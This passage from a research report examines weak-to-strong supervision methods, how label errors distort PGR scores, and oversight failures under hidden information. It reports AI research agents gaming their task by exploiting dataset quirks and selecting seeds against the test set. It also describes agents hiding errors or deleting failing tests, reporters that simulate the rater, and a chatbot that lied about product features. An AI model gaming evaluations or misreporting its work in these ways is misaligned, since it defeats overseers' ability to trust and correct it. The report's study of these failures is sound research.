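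CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between a prediction and a target, and α sets the weight of the second term. The formula is equivalent to training the student on a blend of the two targets. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the student leans towards "no", which rounds to 0. With α at 0.75, the value the team used for its largest students, the blended target is

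0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175

So the student trains towards 17.5% instead of 70%, and it still disagrees with the supervisor. The team raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn what the task is from the weak labels.

A student that relies this heavily on its own predictions could end up giving the same answer to everything. To prevent this, the team set the rounding threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch counted as "yes", which they could do because they had already balanced the datasets.

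With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than naive training.

The rule that half the answers are "yes" has no obvious equivalent in a chess position with dozens of legal moves, and Burns and colleagues consider the method practical only for tasks with a few possible answers. They also saw confidence losses fail when one answer was much more common than the other. Data on harm are often unbalanced in this way, since most requests to an assistant are harmless.

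Even on language tasks, the gain depends on the models. With the small models EleutherAI used, the confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average difference wasn't statistically significant. The 2023 curves also show little benefit at roughly this size. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) compared training objectives and found a slight improvement from the confidence loss, using an α of only 0.2 because its batches were small. A team with only small models would probably have dropped the method that worked best on the largest models.

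For the ChatGPT preferences, the best method was *generative finetuning*. Before the student sees any weak labels, it learns to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies, without information about which reply people preferred. The aim is to make the relevant concepts more salient, meaning easier for the student to represent and use, so that it can draw on them when it trains on the weak labels.

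Generative finetuning raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, from a naive baseline of about 10%. Burns and colleagues also finetuned the ceiling model this way, so the gain isn't due to extra training that only the student received. Some of it may come from the replies used for finetuning, since people or stronger models could have written them. Burns and colleagues think the method could be tried in any domain, but their result is for preferences.

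No method worked in every setting. Of the three, bootstrapping is the most relevant to whether games can help choose methods for judgement tasks, because the team tried it on both chess and human preferences. It was the best method on chess but did not improve results on preferences.

### The same filters on questions, mathematics and chess

One finding from 2023 did hold in both language tasks and chess. *Confidence thresholding*, which keeps only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor is most confident, helped when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping once they reached about 70% to 80%.

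*Trust Functions* offers a more detailed comparison because it applied the same rules for choosing weak labels in three domains. One rule keeps the labels the teacher gives the highest probability. Another keeps those that score highest on a trust function, which uses the teacher's internal activations. The table gives the average gain over naive training in percentage points, calculated from the paper's scores for each teacher-student pair.

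| Labels kept | Multiple-choice questions (8 pairs) | Competition mathematics (4 pairs) | Chess puzzles (8 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher most confident | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Highest trust score | 2.4 | 1.1 | 4.6 |

The trust function works best in all three domains, so chess results alone would have been enough to pick the best method. But they would have made the teacher's confidence look more useful than it is in the other two. Using the teacher's confidence, which requires no correct answers to train a filter, gives more than half the benefit of a trust function on chess but almost none in the other domains.

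Results also varied widely among the students in the chess average. Choosing labels by confidence raised the Qwen3-4B student's score by 9.9 points and lowered the Qwen3-14B student's by 0.6.

EleutherAI tested a filter that didn't require correct answers. It trained simple classifiers on the student's activations to predict the weak labels, then dropped the tenth of the labels that disagreed most with the classifiers' predictions. The resulting students performed worse than naive students.

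The method behind trust functions carries over between three quite different domains, all of which have the correct answers needed to train the filter. The results don't show how well the method would work if the people marking the answers disagreed.

### Methods invented by AI agents

The most deliberate test so far of whether a method that works in one domain works in another is the April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods.

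The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough that a training run took less than two hours. The agents worked on chat preferences, where the model predicts which of two replies is better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then took over. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. The agents proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and posted their findings to a shared forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

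That figure probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some trained many versions of a model with different random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of the search.

This makes the results on other tasks more informative than the 0.97. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and code, where the model judges whether a given solution is correct. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but couldn't add or remove any part of a method.

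Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the agents' best method, which scored 0.97 on preferences, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about twice the best result from human-tuned methods. The agents' second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse.

According to Wen and colleagues, the second-best method failed on code because it relies heavily on the answers the student gives before any training, and Qwen3-4B-Base starts out much worse at judging code than mathematics. A computer can check answers in both domains, so that can't explain why the method worked on one and failed on the other.

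Another trial, on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, used Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The score on held-out data rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

The two accounts differ on which method this was. The shorter one describes it as the agents' most effective, but in the technical account Wen and colleagues identify it as *EM posterior*, which had scored 0.78 on chat preferences. If the technical account is right, nobody has tried the 0.97 method on Sonnet 4.

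EM posterior uses the strong student's own predictions to help correct the weak supervisor's labels. Before any training, the student compares the two replies in both orders and under several wordings of the question. From these comparisons, the method estimates how likely each reply is to be the better one. It also estimates how often the weak supervisor is right on comparisons of this kind, and combines the two estimates with Bayes' rule. The student trains on the corrected labels, its new predictions help correct the labels again, and it trains once more.

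For example, suppose the strong model thinks reply A is better with a probability of 70%. The supervisor picks B, and on comparisons like this one it is right 60% of the time. The corrected probability that A is better is

(0.70 × 0.40) / (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 61%

The label changes from B to A. If the strong model had given A a probability of only 52%, the same calculation would give A about 42%, and the label would stay at B. When the strong model's probabilities are close to even, the method mostly returns the supervisor's labels.

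Wen and colleagues think that is roughly what happened with Sonnet 4. The model's preferences between the two replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they asked in the wrong way, since the model had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first.

In this trial, the method lost its advantage when the model and dataset changed, even though the task still involved preferences between chat replies. Some apparent differences between domains in other studies may therefore be differences between models or datasets.

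Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in the particular data and models they were found on. In one of their case studies, for example, a method with a PGR of 0.93 rewards the student for being confident and for giving consistent answers when the order of the two replies is swapped. That consistency check is sensible for comparing two replies, but someone would have to find a replacement for it in a task that asks whether a single statement is honest, because there is nothing to swap.

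In this experiment, the methods moved from human preferences to checkable tasks. People who want to use games and mathematics as a testing ground for oversight need the opposite direction. The 0.94 on mathematics shows that a method which does well on preferences can also do well where answers are exact. It doesn't follow that a method found on mathematics would do well on preferences, because a search on mathematics could turn up methods that depend on the answers being exact. (Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, have since had agents search on safety benchmarks directly.)

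### Answers without the supervisor

Wen and colleagues ran the search on preferences because the agents kept finding ways to get the right answers on mathematics and code without using the weak supervisor or anything the strong student knew.

Some agents found regularities in how the researchers had assembled the data, which revealed many of the labels. Others computed the labels, as with the unit tests described earlier. The researchers had tried to prevent this, for example by making correct and incorrect solutions equally common at every level of difficulty. But they hadn't predicted any of the tricks the agents found, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new ones. The researchers disqualified these entries and used mathematics and code only to test finished methods.

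PGR can't detect such tricks, because the formula contains only three scores and no information about how the student got its own. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling model 90%, and a program that runs the code 96%, the program's PGR is

(96 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 1.2

It would have the same PGR if the supervisor had never labelled anything.

A common safeguard is to test a method on data that differ from the training data. The researchers held out the harder problems for code and used questions from a different competition for mathematics. Methods that exploited patterns in the data also scored well on these new problems, so the test did not expose them. This makes sense especially for computed answers, because a program that can check an easy solution can often check a hard one too.

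Where rules make answers computable, a high PGR need not mean that weak supervision worked. One test would be to rerun the method with random labels instead of the weak ones. If the score stayed the same, the supervisor had contributed nothing.

This check would need careful interpretation. Wen and colleagues allowed methods that draw on what the strong model has already learned and so make little use of weak labels. Such a method might still help judge honesty if the model has learned something relevant about it, but a method that runs the code would not, because there is no such test for honesty.

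This problem arises when someone, human or AI, searches through many methods and keeps whichever scores best. The chess results described earlier don't have it, because in both *Trust Functions* and the 2023 study, people fixed the training procedure in advance and the student had to write down its move without access to a chess engine.

The confidence loss contains a mild version of the same thing. Its rule that half the answers are "yes" is correct because the researchers built the datasets that way. The student gets this fact from the researchers, not from its supervisor. For a real collection of possibly harmful requests, nobody could supply the right proportion without knowing how many were harmful. Burns and colleagues found that the rule made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but a significant difference for a few.

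### A filter trained on chess hardly works on multiple choice

Trust functions would be far more useful if researchers could train one where answers are plentiful and then use it where there are none.

*Trust Functions* tested this on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The measure is again AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Trust function trained on | Average AUC on the five question sets |
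|---|---|
| The same question set | 0.82 |
| MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions | 0.92 |
| Chess puzzles | 0.56 |

Training on MMLU gave better results than training on questions from the set being tested, probably because MMLU is much larger, with about 100,000 labelled questions compared with 1,000 to 10,000 for most of the other sets. A trust function trained on one source of multiple-choice questions can therefore work well on multiple-choice questions from another.

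AUC varied widely around the average of 0.92, however. With the small Qwen3 model as teacher, it was above 0.99 on three of the five sets, 0.85 on SciQ, and 0.76 on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. SocialIQA is the closest of the five to human judgement, and it also had the lowest AUC with OLMo2-1B as teacher, at 0.69. Near-perfect scores for a filter reading such small models suggest that the three sets above 0.99 may contain some regularity that makes right answers easy to spot. One of them is OpenBookQA, on which EleutherAI's models were also almost perfect.

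The results in mathematics were similar. The researchers trained a trust function on MATH and used it to filter labels for Omni-MATH, a collection of harder problems. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, the trust function's AUC was 0.83, but only 68.5% of the labels that passed the filter were right, compared with 95.3% in chess. The Qwen3-8B student trained on those labels still came within a point of its ceiling.

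The trust function trained on chess had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, so it was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Using games as a testing ground depends on transfer from games to other domains, and this function learned almost nothing in chess that it could use elsewhere.

Calibration error, a common check for reliability, would not have revealed the problem. It is the average difference between a filter's stated probabilities and how often the answers were right. This filter's was 0.034, not much worse than the 0.026 for the filter trained on MMLU. A filter can have a low calibration error while barely distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, for instance by giving every answer a score close to the average accuracy.

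The researchers attribute the failure to the change of format. A trust function reads the teacher's activations at the last piece of text the teacher writes, which is part of a move in chess and an answer choice in a multiple-choice question. "This is right" could plausibly look different in the activations in each case. But the subject changed along with the format, so the experiment can't separate the two. Rewriting the chess puzzles as multiple-choice questions, with four moves to choose from, would help show which matters.

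The researchers also tried to build a general-purpose trust function that would signal correctness in any domain. They trained it on about a million examples of the teacher predicting the next piece of ordinary text, each labeled by whether the prediction was correct. It wasn't reliable even on the kind of data it had trained on.

Other ways of judging a model's answers seem to transfer better between domains, although the evidence is limited. Lang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a strong model knows the answer to a question. They trained it only on ARC, a set of school science questions, but it kept some of its accuracy on reading comprehension, common sense and written mathematics problems.

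*CritICL* (2026) collects written critiques of a small model's mistakes and shows them to a larger model while it works on new problems. The larger model averaged 59.7 on two mathematics benchmarks with critiques from mathematics, 58.4 with critiques from GPQA (a set of difficult science questions), and 59.5 with a mixture. Mistakes such as skipping a step or overlooking a condition occur in both subjects, while misusing a particular formula does not. Writing the critiques in plain language may also help, since the larger model can read them whatever the subject.

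Mathematics and science questions both have agreed answers, so neither result shows what would happen with honesty or harm. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) comes closer to those tasks. It tests methods that draw out a model's knowledge using no labels or only labels for easy cases, on datasets that are less tidy than the usual benchmarks. In some, a feature unrelated to truth stands out more than truth does. Others have far more examples of one answer than of the other, or include questions that can't be answered.

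Every method had trouble with the distracting features, and some also had trouble with the unbalanced data. The methods were often overconfident on normative questions, which ask what is right or good. Combining methods made them more robust to some of the distracting features but didn't solve the problem. The researchers suspect that earlier evaluations were too optimistic because they used idealized datasets.

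## How exact and disputed labels change the score

Wrong labels in a weak-to-strong experiment can cause models to learn the wrong thing, and they can also lower the score of a model that has learned the right thing. To isolate the effect on scoring, we can take three finished models and see how their performance gap recovered (PGR) changes when some of the test labels are wrong.

### Random errors

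Suppose the test consists of yes-or-no questions, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random. A model with true accuracy *a* gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when they are both wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

So the errors multiply every model's accuracy by 1 − 2e and then add e. PGR divides one difference between scores by another. The added e cancels in the subtractions and the factor 1 − 2e cancels in the division, so PGR stays the same.

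With 20% of the labels wrong, the scores from the first example in this report change like this:

| Test labels | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 60 | 75 | 90 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 20% wrong at random | 56 | 65 | 74 | 18 | 0.5 |

Noisy labels make the estimate less certain. On a test of 1,000 questions, the student's score has a standard error of about 1.4 points with correct labels and 1.5 points with noisy ones. As a share of the gap, the error rises from 0.05 when the gap is 30 points to 0.08 when noise shrinks it to 18. Even if the other two scores were known exactly, restoring the original precision would take more than three times as many questions.

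This assumes that every question has the same chance of a wrong label. In practice, some questions are much more disputed than others. If a question's label has probability e of being wrong, a model that switches from a wrong answer to the right one raises its expected credit from e to 1 − e, a gain of 1 − 2e. Improvements on disputed questions, where e is higher, therefore raise the score less.

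Suppose 50 of 100 questions are clear and have no wrong labels, while the other 50 are disputed and have 40% wrong labels. The ceiling model gets 30 more questions right than the supervisor, 15 in each half. The student gets 15 more right than the supervisor, so its true PGR is 0.5. Each extra right answer adds 1 point to the measured score on a clear question, but an average of only 0.2 points (0.6 − 0.4) on a disputed one. The expected measured gap between the ceiling model and the supervisor is therefore 15 × 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 18 points. If all the student's gains are on clear questions, its measured PGR would be 15/18 = 0.83. If they are all on disputed questions, it would be 3/18 = 0.17, so a method that helps with the cases people find hard to judge could look like a failure.

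### Errors that the labels share with the supervisor

Label errors distort the score more when they repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 40 of 100 questions, and the test labels are wrong on 20 of those 40.

| Questions | Supervisor | Test label | Student that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Right | Right | Matches the label |
| 20 | Wrong | Right | Matches the label |
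| 20 | Wrong | Wrong | Contradicts the label |

The supervisor matches the label on 60 + 20 = 80 questions. The perfect student also matches it on 80. The ceiling model trains on labels from the same source, so it can learn their mistakes if those follow a pattern. Suppose it matches all 100. Then

PGR = (80 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0

A student that copied its supervisor on every question would also get 0, while one that made the raters' 20 mistakes and no others would get 1.

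As in the random case, 20% of the labels are wrong, but PGR doesn't distinguish a perfect student from a copy of its supervisor here. Knowing the share of wrong labels therefore isn't enough to tell whether a PGR is reliable.

More generally, let *r* be the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the labels repeat, and assume the labels are otherwise right and the ceiling model matches all of them. A perfect student then gets

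PGR = (1 − 2r) / (1 − r)

A perfect student's score depends on what share of the supervisor's mistakes the labels repeat, regardless of how accurate the supervisor is. The student scores 0.67 if the labels repeat a quarter of those mistakes and −2 if they repeat three quarters.

The training and test labels in the ChatGPT preference experiment could easily share errors. Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor on one half of the human comparisons and also used the labellers' choices as the ground truth for the test. Suppose the labellers tended to prefer longer replies even when these were no better. The supervisor and the ceiling model could both learn that habit, and a student that ignored length would score lower on the test.

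Burns and colleagues say they can't yet explain the poor PGR on preferences. Uniform random errors in the test labels can't be the cause, because they leave PGR unchanged. Shared errors could be part of the reason, but no one can count them from this experiment, because the labellers' choices are its only record of which reply is better.

### How often raters agree

Asking the same person twice gives some idea of the size of the random part. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, had 10 participants repeat some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first found one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons (58.6%).

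Two answers from the same person match when both depart from that person's stable preference or neither does. If each answer departs with probability e, the chance of a match is (1 − e)² + e², which is 0.68 when e is 0.2. So the 20% in the first example is about what this study suggests, but the study is small and some people may really have changed their minds.

Different people disagree too. The figures closest to judgments of research quality come from *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), in which three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports written in answer to a query. Any two of the experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

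Agreement varied by subject. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. The simple derivation requires errors to be spread evenly, and these differences make that unlikely for such labels.

The researchers treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, but that seems too low. If the experts' disagreement came from independent random errors, each expert would be wrong about 17% of the time, and a model that always chose the better report would match a single expert about 83% of the time. It would match the majority of three experts even more often.

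Agreement is lower still in some value-laden tasks. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), linguists labelled evaluative language in texts. Their agreement, on a similar scale, was 0.38 on whether a passage was evaluative and 0.19 or less for "judgement", the category for assessments of people's character and behaviour. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the responses.

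People agree much more when they have a reference answer to check against. For *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), human annotators and GPT-4o mini marked the same solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong. They agreed on 90.9% to 94.8% of the solutions, depending on the problem set, so even this marking contained some errors.

However, raters can all agree and still be wrong, as when a persuasive false statement fools every one of them. This matters especially when language models supply the labels. In *TaP* (2025), people comparing pairs of replies agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, while language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The models may have been more careful than people, or they may have shared biases with each other, and we can't tell which from agreement rates alone. If one language model supervises and another supplies the ground truth,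 a student model could lose points for correcting a mistake that the other two share.

Preference labels clearly contain a lot of random error, and they may well contain shared errors too. None of these studies asked raters directly about honesty or harm. Labels for those probably also contain both kinds, but I'd expect the shared errors to do more damage, because a deceptive answer that fools a weak supervisor may fool the people who write the test labels for the same reason. (Raters can also disagree because their values differ, in which case neither has made an error.)

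### Chess puzzles with several good moves

Chess labels aren't perfectly exact either. Some puzzles have more than one good move, but both the 2023 study and *Trust Functions* count only the listed move as correct.

*Trust Functions* looked at the few moves that passed its filter even though the dataset marked them as wrong. It used Stockfish to compare each move with the listed answer and found that many were about as good or better.

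They also report that 66.1% of the retained moves "lead to a winning mate". This percentage doesn't show how many of the supposedly wrong moves are better than the listed answer, because the listed move may lead to checkmate as well. It is also unclear whether the percentage covers all the retained moves or only those marked wrong.

Some of these cases may come from the way Lichess builds its puzzles. Each move in a solution is supposed to be the only good one, meaning that any other would leave the player considerably worse off. The exception is checkmate in one move, where several moves may give mate and Lichess says that any of them should win the puzzle. The downloadable file still lists only one solution. In a Lichess forum thread, *Am I missing something in the puzzles database*, a user building a chess program describes avoiding this problem by leaving out every puzzle tagged "mate".

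In both studies, a model that finds a checkmate other than the listed solution gets no credit, even though it wins the game. This could affect a fair number of puzzles, since Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* lists about 960,000 one-move puzzles in a collection of roughly six million. The trust function also tends to keep easy puzzles, and a checkmate in one is often easy, so alternative checkmates may explain many of the moves marked wrong.

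These errors are less harmful than the ones shared with a supervisor because they don't reward a student for copying its supervisor's blunders. The listed move is normally still a good move, so a weak supervisor rarely gets credit for a bad one. Models mainly lose credit for other good moves, which can distort PGR if some models lose more credit than others.

Errors in chess labels are also easy to fix. To see whether a move gives checkmate, a program only has to apply the rules of chess. For other moves, "best" is an estimate by Stockfish, which Lichess set to search 40 million positions. Anyone who doubts a label can run a longer search. Exact correctness is useful mainly because researchers can find errors without relying on the people or models that made the labels.

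Honesty labels have no such independent check. Experts may be a good substitute on some tasks, but if they miss the same things as the other raters, the errors stay in the labels.

### Choosing when to stop training

Researchers can also use ground truth while they are still developing a method. One use is deciding when to stop training.

A student that trains too long can pick up its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference data often rose at first, then started to fall well before the end of its first pass through the data.

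To find the best moment to stop, they scored the student against ground truth during training and picked the point where it did best. On preferences, this raised PGR by about 5 percentage points compared with training to the end, a smaller gain than the 15 points on the language tasks. (Picking the highest of several noisy scores probably exaggerates the benefit slightly.)

Burns and colleagues describe stopping by ground truth as cheating. Their legitimate rule for the language tasks, stopping by agreement with held-out weak labels, gave a PGR about 10 points lower, so it captured only about a third of the benefit. It makes sense that weak labels are a poor guide here, since a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would agree with every label.

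Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, give a mathematical reason to stop early. They prove a bound on how far the student's error can differ from its supervisor's. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ √(disagreement between student and supervisor)

If training eliminates all disagreement between the student and the supervisor, the student's error equals the supervisor's. The student must sometimes disagree with the supervisor to do better, but disagreeing can also make it do worse.

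How much early stopping matters depends on the amount of data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a simplified setting in which some labels are wrong. With abundant data, the student reaches a point early in training when it fits every correctly labelled example and none of the wrongly labelled ones. In experiments, its accuracy often then fell to about the supervisor's level or below. With less data, the student could beat its supervisor without early stopping.

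Burns and colleagues trained the students in their main 2023 chess and preference experiments to the end, so those results don't depend on using ground truth to decide when to stop. But stopping by ground truth can make the difference between domains look smaller than it would be in practice. When they combined it with generative finetuning, PGR on preferences rose to about 30% to 40%, which they consider competitive with their language and chess results. That stopping rule requires preference labels, although generative finetuning itself doesn't.

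*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) studies stopping rules that don't need a separate set of trusted labels. The confidence loss also reduces the need for those labels. On language tasks with a large gap between the models, stopping by ground truth instead of weak labels raised PGR by 15 points under naive finetuning, but only about 5 points when the student used the confidence loss.

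### Choosing which method to keep

Researchers also need ground truth to learn which methods work. Burns and colleagues checked their students against it many times while developing their methods. They held out the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language datasets until the end, which was a good way to limit the risk of choosing methods that only suited the data they had tried. However, the held-out tests needed ground truth too.

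*Trust Functions* also used correct answers to make smaller choices. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers set the number of training examples for each student by counting the teacher's correct labels, up to a limit of 2,000. For chess, they tried several settings for generating moves and reported each model's best score. They applied the same rules to the competing methods, so the comparison is reasonably fair. However, someone supervising honesty couldn't make these choices in the same way.

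The AI agents that searched for weak-to-strong methods at Anthropic depended on ground truth even more, because their goal was to raise PGR. Anthropic calls the task "outcome-gradable" and notes that most alignment research isn't.

If the test labels contain only uniform random errors, they can still guide the choice of a method. A better student still gets a higher score on average, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. But luck plays a larger part. Suppose someone compares twenty equally good methods on the 1,000-question test and keeps the winner. If the chance errors are independent, the winner's PGR will look about 0.09 too high on average with correct labels, and about 0.16 too high with 20% of them wrong. (In practice the methods would share some of their luck, because they face the same questions, so the effect would be smaller.)

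Shared errors can lead to the wrong choice even with unlimited data. In the earlier example, a student that made the raters' 20 mistakes had a PGR of 1, and a student that made no mistakes had a PGR of 0. Anyone using PGR to choose between their training methods would keep the one that produced the worse student. Using PGR to decide when to stop training would favor the worse student in the same way.

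*Trust Functions* includes a procedure that needs only a small set of trusted labels. Instead of keeping a fixed number of weak labels, the researchers set a limit on how many of the kept labels may be wrong. They try different cutoffs for the trust score, count the wrong labels above each cutoff in the small set, and add a margin for chance:

upper bound = observed share wrong + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

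Here *n* is the number of labels in the small set that are above the cutoff, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. If *n* is 500, 4% of those labels are wrong, and δ is 5%, the bound is about 4% + 5.5% = 9.5%. With a limit of 10%, the procedure kept 16.1% of the chess labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong.

This is practical wherever someone can check a few hundred answers reliably. For honesty, the trusted labels might repeat half of the supervisor's mistakes. An 8% error rate would then look like 4%, and the 9.5% bound would apply only to disagreement with the raters, so the true error rate could be higher. Burns and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reliably estimate a student's error without labels. Until someone can, people supervising honesty will have to choose methods and stopping points using labels whose errors they can't fully check.

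## Hidden information, changing rules and conflicting values

A chess position has four properties that a research report lacks: exact correctness, full observability, fixed rules and one agreed objective. Each of the last three, when missing, makes supervision go wrong in a different way.

### What the supervisor cannot see

A weak chess model has the whole board position as input. When it picks a bad move, a better player given the same position would have chosen better. Someone overseeing an AI agent may instead lack the information they need. For example, the agent reports that it has fixed a bug, and the overseer reads the report but not the thousands of commands the agent ran. If the report leaves out that the agent deleted a failing test, even a skilled reader won't find out from it.

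Suppose a supervisor labels 100 pieces of an agent's work as good or bad. Thirty look good, so the supervisor labels them "good", but half of those are bad in ways the supervisor can't see. The other 70 look bad and are bad. So 15 of the 100 labels are wrong.

More care wouldn't help, because the 15 bad pieces look exactly like the 15 good ones. Labelling all thirty "bad" would also produce 15 wrong labels. A vote among ten supervisors doesn't help if they all see the same thing, and labelling a million pieces of work would still get 15% of them wrong, or 150,000.

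Suppose a strong student that can see everything trains on these labels. It matches all of them if it answers "good" whenever the work looks good to the supervisor, but only 85% if it answers truthfully. More data makes the wrong rule's advantage clearer. If the same number of errors were random, truthful answers would still match 85% of the labels, but no other rule would match more.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI system that runs a vault containing a diamond. The owners can see the diamond only through a camera. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show if the system follows a given plan. To predict well, it has to account for any tampering with the camera, so in some sense it "knows" about the tampering. The owners want to train another part, the *reporter*, to tell them what the system knows.

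People could train the reporter on scenarios so simple that they are sure of the answers, and hope that it generalizes to the others. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* puts what the system knows into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the camera picture and gives that as its answer. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

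With perfect training labels, both reporters fit the data equally well. If people make any mistakes in the labels, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. In the example of the 100 pieces of work, it would match every label.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposed remedy, which is to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. The human simulator has to give the same answer whenever the camera shows the same picture, whether the diamond is safe or stolen. But a reporter could also earn the reward by varying its answers with some irrelevant detail of the world.

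*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would judge true can do just as well in training as an honest one. The paper calls a variable *latent* for people who can't observe it directly. In its example, developers train an AI system to answer questions about weather reports, which give temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine. The developers can check the system's answers about temperature, but not about sunshine.

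The theorem is about certainty, so it doesn't show that such training usually fails. It also doesn't cover methods that look inside the model.

The line between not seeing and not understanding isn't sharp. Friedl and colleagues also describe a drone that streams its laser-scanner readings to its operator, who can see all the data but can't make out any objects in them. Similarly, a weak chess player can see the whole board but not understand a sacrifice that pays off fifteen moves later. Weak players may all misjudge such a move in the same way, but a longer search from the same board can correct them.

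### Training an agent to look good

In the example, the labels don't affect the agent's work, but when labels are used as rewards, the agent can change its work to get better labels.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF for raters who see only part of what happened. They assume that a rater considers everything that might have happened, given what they saw, and averages its value:

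apparent value = sum of (probability the rater gives to each possibility × its true value)

One of their examples is an agent that installs software. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose success is worth 10 points, failure −5 and not trying 0, and an attempt succeeds half the time. If the log shows errors, the rater knows what happened, so the apparent value of trying equals the true value:

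0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5

The agent can also turn off error messages. After a failure, the log then contains nothing about the installation. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent didn't try and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. The empty log is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 to the rater, so the apparent value of trying with error messages off is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 4.75

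The true value is still 2.5, but training would favour hiding the errors. Collecting more ratings would only estimate the 4.75 more precisely.

Lang, Foote and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. In the opposite failure, *overjustification*, an agent does worse work to avoid being underrated, for example by filling the log with details the rater doesn't want. They prove a result for cases where events fully determine what the rater sees. If a policy has the highest apparent value but not the highest true value, it must show at least one of these failures compared with a policy that has the highest true value but not the highest apparent value.

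They also tried building the rater's limited view into the training. This produced the best behaviour in three of four toy cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had turned off error messages, so it was impossible to tell from the ratings whether the rater minded them being off. The method also requires knowing what the rater believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler method for some cases, showing the reward model only what the rater saw.

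*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing hidden information by itself. A chatbot advises customers who want, say, a television with 8K resolution. It sees a table of every product's features, but the customers don't. Each outcome has an exact score. Buying nothing scores 0, buying an unsuitable product scores −1, and buying a suitable one scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

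The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater had learned more about how the purchase turned out. A language model played the customer and gave the ratings. In the main experiments, this supervisor had 70 billion parameters and the chatbots had 7 or 8 billion, so it was limited mainly by missing information, not by its size.

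Two hundred people then used the two versions:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first version looks slightly better when judged by satisfaction after the conversation, but it had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The evidence here, unlike a chess position, came from the model being evaluated.

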